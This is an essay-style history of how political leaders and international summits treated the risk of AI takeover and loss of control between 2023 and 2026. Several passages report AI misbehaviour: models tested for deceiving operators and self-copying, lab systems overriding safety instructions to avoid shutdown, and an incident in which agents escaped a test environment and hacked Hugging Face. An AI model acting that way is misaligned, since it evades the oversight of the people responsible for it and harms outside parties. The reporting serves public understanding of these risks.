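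Sunak was more candid about the risks of AI than any earlier prime minister. His government published its analysis of them, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, which he called a highly unusual step. He offered the public information and protection but no part in the decision, promising listeners "peace of mind" and telling them they could trust him to make the right long-term decisions. Experts objected in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* that he was still too concerned with speculative catastrophes and not enough with harm AI was already doing.

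### The guests at Bletchley Park

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at the country house where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. Matt Clifford, one of its main organisers, said that about 100 people would attend because the venue was small and the government wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

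The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 27 governments besides the host's, 7 multilateral organisations, 40 companies and related bodies, and 46 institutions from academia and civil society. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that half of the 40 companies and related bodies had their headquarters in the United States. China's government also attended, and Sunak had defended its invitation in his speech.

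Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak, calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 5.5 million British workers, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the campaign Connected by Data. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces much of it. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that concentrated on the "remote" existential risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted attention for people whom an algorithm had fired or had refused a loan because of their postcode. Kate Bell of the TUC said that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people to shape the future of AI.

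The guest list partly supports them. It includes no trade unions, although unions in the letter's coalition represented tens of millions of workers. It does include critics of the industry, among them Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which both signed the letter, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Academic and civil society institutions outnumbered companies. The organisers mostly invited people who study AI, build it or use it in government, and left out organisations that represent the people it affects.

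This omission mattered even for a meeting about takeover. Workers whose managers have stopped checking an automated decision have seen passive loss of control firsthand. They could have told ministers how quickly a supervisor starts deferring to a machine and how hard it is to get a mistake corrected. No laboratory test of a new model would reveal these things.

### The declaration's wording on control

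On the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns that substantial risks might arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", with the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It does not mention extinction, superintelligence or permanent loss of control, and its language is far milder than Sunak's the week before.

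The declaration was still an achievement. The United States and China both accepted that developers might fail to control their most advanced systems, so neither could later dismiss the idea as the other's propaganda. Agreement probably required vague wording. "Issues of control" could mean a chatbot that ignores an instruction or a machine that seizes power, and a government that believed in only the first could accept the phrase. The countries promised further summits and an "inclusive global dialogue", but they did not commit to consulting their citizens. They mentioned ordinary people mainly as users of public services and as a public whose trust in AI they hoped to build.

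The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) used more definite language, listing loss of control among the new institute's first four areas of testing. Officials planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves without help or adapt when people tried to intervene, and to track whether developers could use AI to build more powerful AI. The institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. The countries at the summit also agreed to the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

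### Harris: "is that not existential for him?"

Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, responded to the summit's agenda on its opening day in a speech at the US embassy in London. She accepted that AI might endanger humanity's existence and that this called for global action. But she also asked her audience to consider an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm ("Is that not existential for him?"), a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father who is wrongly jailed because of biased facial recognition.

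If Harris's comparison is about scale, it relies on two meanings of "existential". A wrongful imprisonment can wreck a family, but a court can still free the father and compensate him, whereas no one would be left to remedy extinction. A faulty brake is also existential for the driver in Harris's sense, so a harm can be existential in that sense without warranting a world summit.

Her point about the agenda is stronger. The harms she described had identifiable victims and fairly well understood remedies, so a government that worked on them could expect results. Because she called them additional threats, she had to show only that they deserved attention too, and she did. It is less clear that they deserved it at this meeting. Congress could regulate insurers' algorithms or police cameras without asking China, but no country can protect itself alone from a system that escapes control somewhere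 else. International meetings are scarce, and there is a good case for using them for problems that need several governments.

One reply is that Bletchley was the most prominent political event on AI that year, so its agenda would influence what ministers and journalists cared about at home. The strength of that reply depends on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Whether or not it does, the two subjects were closer than either side tended to admit, since an insurer that lets an unchecked program cut off a patient is a small example of passive loss of control.

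### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

American senators had begun their own closed discussions on 13 September, the day of von der Leyen's speech. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, organised nine AI Insight Forums with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Schumer thought AI was developing too quickly for the Senate's usual committee hearings. All 100 senators could attend the first forum, which VentureBeat described as a crash course on subjects from copyright to existential risk. The guests included Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and representatives of trade unions and civil rights groups.

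Schumer defended closing the meetings by saying that privacy made people frank. After the first session, he said in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that the participants had "talked to each other unvarnished". More than 60 senators came, but some colleagues were angry. Josh Hawley, a Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party" for big technology companies. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that billionaires were lobbying senators behind closed doors. Senators also had to submit their questions in writing, so they couldn't press a witness who avoided answering.

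Schumer's argument for privacy had some force, since at a public hearing senators may perform for the cameras and company witnesses may say only what their lawyers have approved. But the Senate had already discussed extreme risks in the open. Bengio, Russell and Amodei had testified at a televised hearing in July, before a subcommittee on which Hawley was the senior Republican. Bengio and Russell, who returned for Schumer's December session on "doomsday scenarios", had evidently not needed privacy to speak.

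### Thirty seconds on doomsday

That session, officially the forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", took place on 6 December with seventeen participants. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) said the goal was "not to cause panic" but to consider what guardrails, if any, would prevent long-term harm. He mentioned the push to build a superintelligence so powerful that people would see it as a "digital god", and asked whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed down. "Thankfully, we don't have to answer these questions ourselves," he added, since leading experts had come to help. Some of the questions were technical, but people elect senators to decide questions like how far to slow a dangerous technology when rivals may not slow down.

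He then gave each participant thirty seconds or less to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", their estimates of the probability of disaster and of a good outcome from AGI. Most of what is known about the answers comes from interviews that participants gave to Miller. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a double-digit figure but did not think an exact number was useful, because any such risk was unacceptable. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst, compared doom from AGI with other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator. Russell rejected the question, saying that it treated the outcome like the weather when the outcome depended on what people chose to do.

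Russell also noticed that several people had put their p(doom) at zero, and that they were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in AI. He thought their interests had shaped their beliefs. The reverse may also be true, because people who see no danger are more willing to invest in AI companies or work for them. In either case, the zeros they gave in private are awkward for the theory that privacy brings candour. Either they meant what they said or privacy had not made them more candid.

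The participants' written statements, some of which they published themselves, showed more disagreement than the official summary. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose, uncertain claims. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, nevertheless listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree, including that research on preventing misalignment was key to reducing existential risk. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, he told reporters that the panel had taken a calmer approach than many public warnings, but without a transcript, nobody outside the room could check this against what people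 had said.

Few senators could check it either. Apart from the four hosts, Miller lists only Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla as attending any of the session, though staff filled the room. A private seminar can be a good way to teach legislators about a difficult subject, but a recording would have let the other 94 senators learn from this one too.

### From the forums to the 2024 roadmap

When the forums ended, Axios (2023) reported that industry and policymakers hoped they would lead to significant work on legislation in 2024. Fortune (2023) credited them with rare agreement between the parties, while Schumer called a comprehensive law "exceedingly ambitious". In May 2024 the four hosts published a roadmap for the Senate's committees. They recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, and encouraged companies to test their systems and hold back any that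 failed to meet industry standards.

Little from the doomsday session appeared in the senators' recommendations. They acknowledged great uncertainty about AGI and asked committees to define it better, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then work out a policy. After nine forums, the senators passed on much the same questions that Schumer had asked his experts. They did not propose licensing frontier models, limiting computing power or holding a public inquiry. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law that year.

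### What closed discussion gained and lost

Privacy was most clearly useful in diplomacy. At the open Security Council meeting in July, China's ambassador had accused some developed countries of seeking technological hegemony and building exclusive clubs. Less than four months later, his government accepted a common text with the United States. Negotiators can concede wording more easily in private. Testing also requires some secrecy, since companies would be reluctant to give a government access to unreleased models if it published everything it found.

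Public speeches deserve more credit than closed meetings for the institutions that came out of 2023. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in a speech before the summit, and said in the same speech that he would propose an expert panel and a scientific report. Von der Leyen had already called for a similar panel in a speech to the European Parliament.

The public mainly lost the means to judge the discussion. Anyone can see from the Security Council's record which government wanted a treaty and which doubted that there was anything to discuss. For Bletchley, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the main points of the first day's roundtables but does not provide a transcript. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the March letter, was on the guest list, so someone at the summit could have argued for a pause, but the public has no full record of whether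 anyone did or how the ministers replied.

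## Paris, Beijing and New Delhi: leaders turn to competition, 2025 to mid-2026

In May 2024, governments were still becoming more specific about loss of control. At a summit in Seoul, the follow-up to Bletchley, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union warned of models that might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the leaders on the main stage wanted to talk about investment and said little about losing control of AI.

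### Paris, February 2025

France dropped the word "safety" and called its meeting the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. But those who wanted to discuss loss of control mostly did so at the roughly 100 side events.

Emmanuel Macron closed the first day by telling investors that France was "back in the race" and had secured €109 billion for AI (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He promised to approve data centres as urgently as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral, and left regulation to the next day's talks with other leaders. He did not mention loss of control. DW reported that in his closing address he asked for less red tape but also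 for rules to make AI trustworthy.

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and co-chair of the summit, acknowledged that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, according to the text on his official website, PMIndia. He answered that only humans held "the key to our collective future and shared destiny". That is true today, but the people he was answering fear that a system could outwit humans and take control of that future. Modi urged leaders to "discuss openly" how to govern AI, though he called unemployment its most feared disruption.

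The American vice-president was blunter. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," Vance (2025) said in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, adding that he had come to talk about opportunity. According to an AP report in The Journal, he also said that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety" and referred derisively to Kamala Harris's 2023 speech in London.

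Vance argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies. This is a reasonable worry about badly designed rules, because large companies can afford lawyers and inspections that start-ups cannot, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Near the end of his speech, he described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. Like Vladimir Putin in 2017, he assumed that AI would serve whoever had it. He added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window, but focus matters".

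Vance also promised American workers "a seat at the table" for all major federal policy decisions. Trade unions had asked for something similar before Bletchley. He did not explain how workers would be included, and he was talking about wages and jobs, not about whether to build superintelligence.

### The Paris statement and the two refusals

About 60 countries, including China, signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement covers wider access to AI, its effects on work, its energy use and the need for cooperation. The signatories commended the earlier summits' work on safety but did not repeat Bletchley's warning about control. A few days earlier, the newsletter Transformer had published a leaked draft in *Leaked*, where experts called it a "wasted opportunity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called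 the summit a "missed opportunity". Unions and campaigners had said the same of Bletchley, but for the opposite reason.

Britain and the United States did not sign the statement. Downing Street said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. A spokesman said, "This isn't about the US" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

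The "harder questions" may have included loss of control, though ministers did not say so. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days later, and its staff continued to study how to prevent AI systems from undermining human control. Britain's explanation is also odd because the Paris statement covered only civilian uses of AI, as the texts from earlier summits had, and a British government had already accepted that limit.

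Parliament learned little more about the refusal. Lord Effingham asked about it in the House of Lords on 7 July, and Twycross (2025), a minister, replied by letter on 24 July. The main reason she gave was almost word for word what Downing Street had told reporters in February. She added that the government still meant to introduce AI legislation.

The Law Gazette noted that the Americans gave no official reason. CSIS mentions reports that they disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Nothing on record suggests that they thought the statement was too weak on safety, so the two governments seem to have declined to sign for opposite reasons.

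### Von der Leyen's forecast

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke straight after Vance in Paris, though he did not stay to listen. She said leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced plans to raise €200 billion in public and private investment.

Von der Leyen went further at a conference on the EU budget on 20 May 2025. She said that when governments negotiated the current budget, they had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that the Commission now expected it "already next year". When researchers asked the Commission for the documents behind this forecast, it pointed to public remarks by company heads, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. In November dozens of scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the claim, arguing that she had treated marketing by companies with a financial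 interest as scientific evidence.

The critics were right that von der Leyen had poor evidence for her forecast. She could have drawn on the Commission's own scientific service or the *International AI Safety Report*, which had come out in January with a much fuller account of what experts disagreed about. But a poorly sourced forecast can still be true, and AI has improved so much since then that hers looks a good deal better than the evidence she had for it.

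For public debate, it matters more that von der Leyen used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget. Anyone who expects machines to reason almost as well as people within a year has a strong reason to ask parliaments what limits they want on AI. She had relied on some of the same executives in 2023, when she quoted the Statement on AI Risk, which Altman and Amodei had signed.

### What Chinese leaders meant by "controllable"

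Xi Jinping held another Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025. According to the summary in state media, he said the technology brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He asked officials to speed up work on laws and to build systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. He also wanted China to become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software. As in 2018, he said AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable".

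The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong*, has at least three uses in official documents:

- **Control over supply.** The common phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", refers to freedom from foreign suppliers.
- **Control by users and operators.** Ethical norms that a government committee issued in 2021 give people the right to stop an AI system at any time, and require that AI always remain under human control.
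- **Control by the state.** Officials also expect to govern what AI systems tell the public. Rules of 2023 require services that generate text or images to uphold "core socialist values".

Xi again did not say which kind of control he meant. Only human control over the machine has much to do with takeover, because a model could run entirely on Chinese chips and satisfy the censors even if no one could correct it.

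Chinese officials had by then described takeover plainly, in documents that few people outside the field read. In September 2024, a national standards committee published a safety framework warning that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. That warning was more explicit than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. A second version of the framework, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

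At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host, and said that balancing development and security urgently required more "consensus from the entire society". At the same conference, Geoffrey Hinton compared developing AI to raising a tiger cub.

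Li's remark about consensus was unusual for a head of government in 2025, but he proposed no way for society to reach it. Chinese regulators publish many draft rules on AI and take written comments, usually on matters such as labels for synthetic images. The public cannot use that process to ask whether anyone should build superintelligence. Politburo sessions are closed, and censorship limits how far people can criticise the party's plans. There was no open debate on takeover in parliament or among citizens when Xi and Li made their statements. Xi himself promoted the new organisation at an Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025, mainly as a way of sharing AI's benefits.

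### New Delhi, February 2026

At India's AI Impact Summit on 19 February, Modi made the clearest statement about control by a head of government there. He said AI should have "an open sky", but command must stay in human hands. He compared AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route and leaves the final decision to the driver (PMIndia, *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

Satellite navigation can only suggest a route, so Modi's comparison leaves out AI systems that act for themselves, such as agents that write and run software or move money. It illustrates passive loss of control, perhaps better than he intended, since drivers sometimes follow a bad route because they have stopped looking at the road. He also compared AI to nuclear power, which could destroy or help, depending on its direction. He said some people see fear in AI and others see fortune, and that India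 sees fortune.

Modi said that transparency was the greatest safeguard, objected to countries and companies developing AI confidentially, and called for shared code. He recommended transparent "glass box" safety rules to the other leaders, according to PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Open code would let more people look for faults, but anyone could then run a powerful model outside its developer's control, and nobody could recall it.

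Macron told the summit that AI had become "a major field of strategic competition", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). He dwelt on the danger to children, asking India to join European countries in keeping them off social media, and again did not mention loss of control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, did raise human control, and wanted a new UN scientific panel to help secure it. The American delegation warned against centralised control of the technology, as Forster (2026) reported for AFP.

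Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, talked about superintelligence more directly than any of the national leaders did. He said the world might be only a couple of years away from "early versions of true superintelligence", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). No head of government at the summit said publicly what their country would do if Altman was right.

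The summit ended with a declaration that contained voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments (Malay Mail, 2026). Its signatories wanted secure AI because it would build trust and bring social and economic benefits. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all signed, MeriTalk noted. At first 86 countries and two organisations endorsed it, and the Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), later counted 91 in all.

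| Summit | Endorsed by | US, UK and China | Warning about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, plus regional bodies | China only | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | All three | None |

Agreement on a text is a poor measure of progress on the risk of AI takeover, because countries could sign the broadest of the three declarations without accepting that the danger existed. Companies made more specific commitments about money, and the New Delhi summit closed with pledges of about $200 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

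India also involved far more ordinary people than Britain or France had. Crowds visited the exhibition, and 250,946 people took a "Responsible AI Pledge" within 24 hours, which New India Samachar celebrated as a Guinness World Record. They promised the government that they would use AI ethically, but the government did not ask them what they thought it should permit. Governments meanwhile circulated the draft declaration among themselves. The 10 February copy sent to EU member states, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), was marked for restricted distribution.

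### Two popes and five former leaders

Some of the most prominent statements about human control in these months came from people with no AI industry to promote. In a message to Macron before the Paris summit, Pope Francis repeated an earlier appeal to protect a space for meaningful human control over the choices AI programs make, and warned that without it AI could threaten human dignity (Vatican, 2025). The Vatican had already said in a January 2025 document that the prospect of autonomous weapons threatening humanity's survival deserved serious attention.

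Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had written about workers' rights in the industrial revolution, and the new pope thought AI raised similar questions of dignity, justice and labour. In May 2026 he made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. The Future of Life Institute gave its title in English as *Magnificent Humanity*. An encyclical can start discussions in parishes and schools that a summit communiqué would not reach, but it is still top-down teaching and does not oblige governments to listen to what people there conclude.

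The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, asked governments for "a more inclusive global dialogue on AI governance" in their statement *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. The statement is undated, but it names Juan Manuel Santos as the group's chair, a post he took up in November 2024. In an earlier open letter, published in February 2024, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute had listed ungoverned AI among threats to humanity's existence.

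Five former presidents and prime ministers, from Colombia, Norway, New Zealand, Mongolia and Ireland, signed the later statement. They rejected the claim that "geopolitical competition matters more than public safety", which was almost a direct reply to the mood in Paris. Their urgent concerns were military use and weapons of mass destruction, the rule of law and human rights, and the environment, but did not include takeover. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng also signed, although all three had warned elsewhere that AI might cause human extinction. They may have accepted a narrower list to gain more support. The signatories gave the UN an essential role in the dialogue but did not say how anyone other than governments and experts would take part.

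### Why the tone changed

Economic rivalry is the explanation leaders came closest to giving for this turn to competition. In January 2025 Donald Trump presented Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones at an apparently much lower cost. Macron cited both in New Delhi when he described how the landscape had shifted. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a "widening three-way rift" at the Paris summit. Rivalry may also explain von der Leyen's change of emphasis. She held the same office throughout, but turned from extinction to investment after a report she had commissioned warned in September 2024 that Europe was falling behind.

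But leaders were competing in 2023 as well, when Rishi Sunak and his deputy talked openly about losing control while trying to make Britain a centre for the industry. Xi kept naming risks as he pushed for self-reliance, and Altman talked about superintelligence while raising money to build it. So rivalry explains the wish to go faster better than it explains the silence about losing control. The audience was probably part of the reason for that silence. Macron was asking investors to put billions into French data centres, and it would have been awkward to warn them that the technology might escape human control.

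If leaders had grown more doubtful about the risk, one would expect some of them to cite evidence, but Modi and Vance only made assertions. Evidence of the risk was also growing. The *International AI Safety Report*, published less than two weeks before the Paris summit, found that some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of abilities that could undermine oversight. Experts still agreed that existing systems could not escape control, which might have led a busy prime minister to focus on other concerns. In Britain, though, top leaders' silence did not mean that the government dismissed the risk. The House of Lords Library quotes Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, as saying in December 2025 that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it warranted "close attention".

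A change of government clearly mattered in Washington. Harris had accepted in 2023 that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and her successor ridiculed her speech. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* links the American position in Paris to the new administration's wider campaign against regulation and what it called censorship. But a change of government does not explain the shift well elsewhere. Macron, Modi, Xi and von der Leyen had all been in office since before the Bletchley summit. Britain did change government, but Labour had promised in its manifesto to impose binding rules on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which the Conservatives had declined to do.

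The apparent change was also partly due to the change of hosts. Macron had wanted a stronger European AI industry since 2018, and Modi had long promoted digital technology as a route to development. Neither had made extinction a theme, as Sunak had. As hosts, they chose the title, the guests and most of the agenda, and nobody at the summits could make a leader say what would happen if a system escaped control. An interviewer could at least raise the subject, as Fox Business did in April 2026 when it put the idea of an AI "kill switch" to Trump, who agreed that there should be one.

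## The United States and the United Nations, autumn 2026: extinction warnings become a public quarrel

In April 2026, Donald Trump agreed that AI should have a "kill switch", but in September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Between those remarks, AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and employees of the companies that built them had begun warning publicly that AI might kill everyone. In about two weeks, the argument spread from researchers' social media posts to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

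### A resignation and an estimate

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry, and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said his colleagues could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone, as Bill Hibbard had argued from outside the industry in 2003.

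Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and it is much higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates of 2% to 10% for a catastrophe by 2100. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance per decade would compound to about 54% by 2100. The risk may instead be greatest when companies first build superintelligence, but the two estimates are still far apart.

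Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings don't fit well with some people's suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Coxon was leaving the industry. The suspicion fits Hubinger's warning only slightly better, because few companies would promote themselves by saying they have no plan.

### "The whole thing is a hoax"

As Trump was leaving Dallas on 10 September, reporters asked him whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). He was concerned about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. The same week, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, and that he hoped others would too.

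On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. The next day, CNA (2026) reported in *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* that Trump had blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Hagstrom (2026) reported in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* that Trump also insisted AI would do "more good than bad".

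Trump made his most categorical statement on 14 September, when he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who took the call live during a panel discussion. Trump said that neither robots nor AI would be taking over, and added, "The whole thing is a hoax." According to *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'* (Nair, 2026), he also said that people would have to act "prudently", and suggested that the resistance to AI might come from "political people" or from China. Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI developers need, praised Trump's understanding of the subject.

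Calling something a hoax implies that somebody is lying, which goes further than calling it unlikely. The culprits Trump suggested did not fit the people who had spoken up. Amodei runs one of the companies that a slowdown would hold back, and Hubinger works for him. They may be badly mistaken, but it is hard to see what either would gain by helping China.

Trump's April remark about a kill switch is only just compatible with all this. He may have thought of a kill switch as an ordinary safety device, like the emergency stop on a factory lathe. But people who fear takeover worry that a capable system would find a way around its off switch, and his reply to Fox Business, "there should be", did not address that. According to *Trump Handlers Cut Event When He Gets Asked an Extremely Awkward AI Question* (Wilkins, 2026), Trump had expressed concern about the dangers of AI before he became a leading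 opponent of regulation.

### The UN panel's brief on losing human control

In 2025, the UN General Assembly had created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which could assess how seriously to take such warnings. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's mandate, described in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), is to set out where scientists agree and disagree without telling governments what to do.

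In its first report, in July, the panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems were lacking. Rudaw quotes its conclusion that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The members also mentioned laboratory tests in which systems overrode their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The panel published a shorter brief on 21 September, the day before world leaders began to speak at the General Assembly. It covered AI agents, misalignment and the risk of losing human control. Its main evidence was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) summarises the warning as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

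The incident was better evidence than a laboratory test in one respect, because the agents damaged a real company that had not agreed to take part. It was still far from a takeover, since people discovered and investigated it. A finding of "slight but real" risk does not settle what governments should do. One government may think a slight chance of irreversible harm justifies slowing down, while another accepts it for the sake of new medicines or a lead over China. The panel's mandate did not allow it to choose between these positions.

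### The General Assembly, 22 September

António Guterres opened the debate with his farewell address as secretary-general. He told leaders that power over AI was highly concentrated and that the technology was "racing ahead of our ability to understand its full consequences", as Moyo (2026) reported in *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*. A few days earlier, he had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality.

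Guterres asked governments to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI". Employees of the leading companies had made a similar request in July. Such conditions would give governments the means to slow AI development without committing them to do so. He also wanted countries to work towards a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

Trump spoke less than an hour later and said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), he promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", but said his government would watch the technology closely.

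Trump also claimed that the people warning that AI would kill everyone had once said the same of global warming, giving it 12 years. It is fair to check forecasters' records, but Trump misdescribed this one. As Borenstein points out, the 2018 UN climate report that Trump had in mind said that a temperature threshold was 12 years away, not that everyone would die. The people were also different, since the September warnings came mainly from AI researchers and company heads, most of whom had never been known for climate predictions.

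In the same speech, Trump announced that artificial intelligence would officially be called "super intelligence". He explained a week later that he wanted the new name in government documents "because it's not artificial", according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). The leaders who spoke after him at the UN kept saying "artificial intelligence". "Superintelligence" already had a much narrower meaning, so if officials use the word for every chatbot, voters will find it harder to tell what a proposal to ban superintelligence would ban.

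Other leaders mostly took positions between these two:

- **Emmanuel Macron** wanted governments to be able to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". He also said that a race to build frontier models was under way and that France meant to take part. His most urgent appeal was about protecting children.
- **Alexander Stubb**, Finland's president, said that humans "can and should be in the driver's seat". He listed competing, cooperating and slowing down as the choices, and preferred cooperation.
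- **Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva** of Brazil accused a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel.
- **Lee Jae Myung** of South Korea was more worried that AI would deepen inequality.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global principles at a business meeting nearby.

Stubb was unusual in naming a slowdown as a real option, though he did not choose it. Macron's demand for audits was more practical than his speeches in Paris and New Delhi, where he had said nothing about losing control of AI. But an audit measures what a model can do, and France would still need to decide what result should stop a release, including the release of a French model.

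AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements that week, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Guterres remembered two leaders besides himself mentioning it in 2017. The count includes speeches about jobs, schools and access to computing power, so it does not show how many governments were worried about takeover.

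### Henry Hoffmann's criticism

Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, thought neither Guterres nor Trump had helped. He told Borenstein that one had made the issue into "a science-fiction movie" and the other into "a nonissue". He said both pushed people "to pick a team" when they should be asking which mechanisms would give people control over powerful autonomous systems.

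The criticism fits Guterres's most quotable line, "Killer robots must have no place in our future." He was talking about autonomous weapons, which are a serious subject but a different one from AI takeover, because a weapon that kills on its own may still be doing what an army wants. Listeners who remembered only that line would have misunderstood what the UN's own scientists had reported the day before. Boris Johnson had caused similar confusion in 2019 by talking about terminators.

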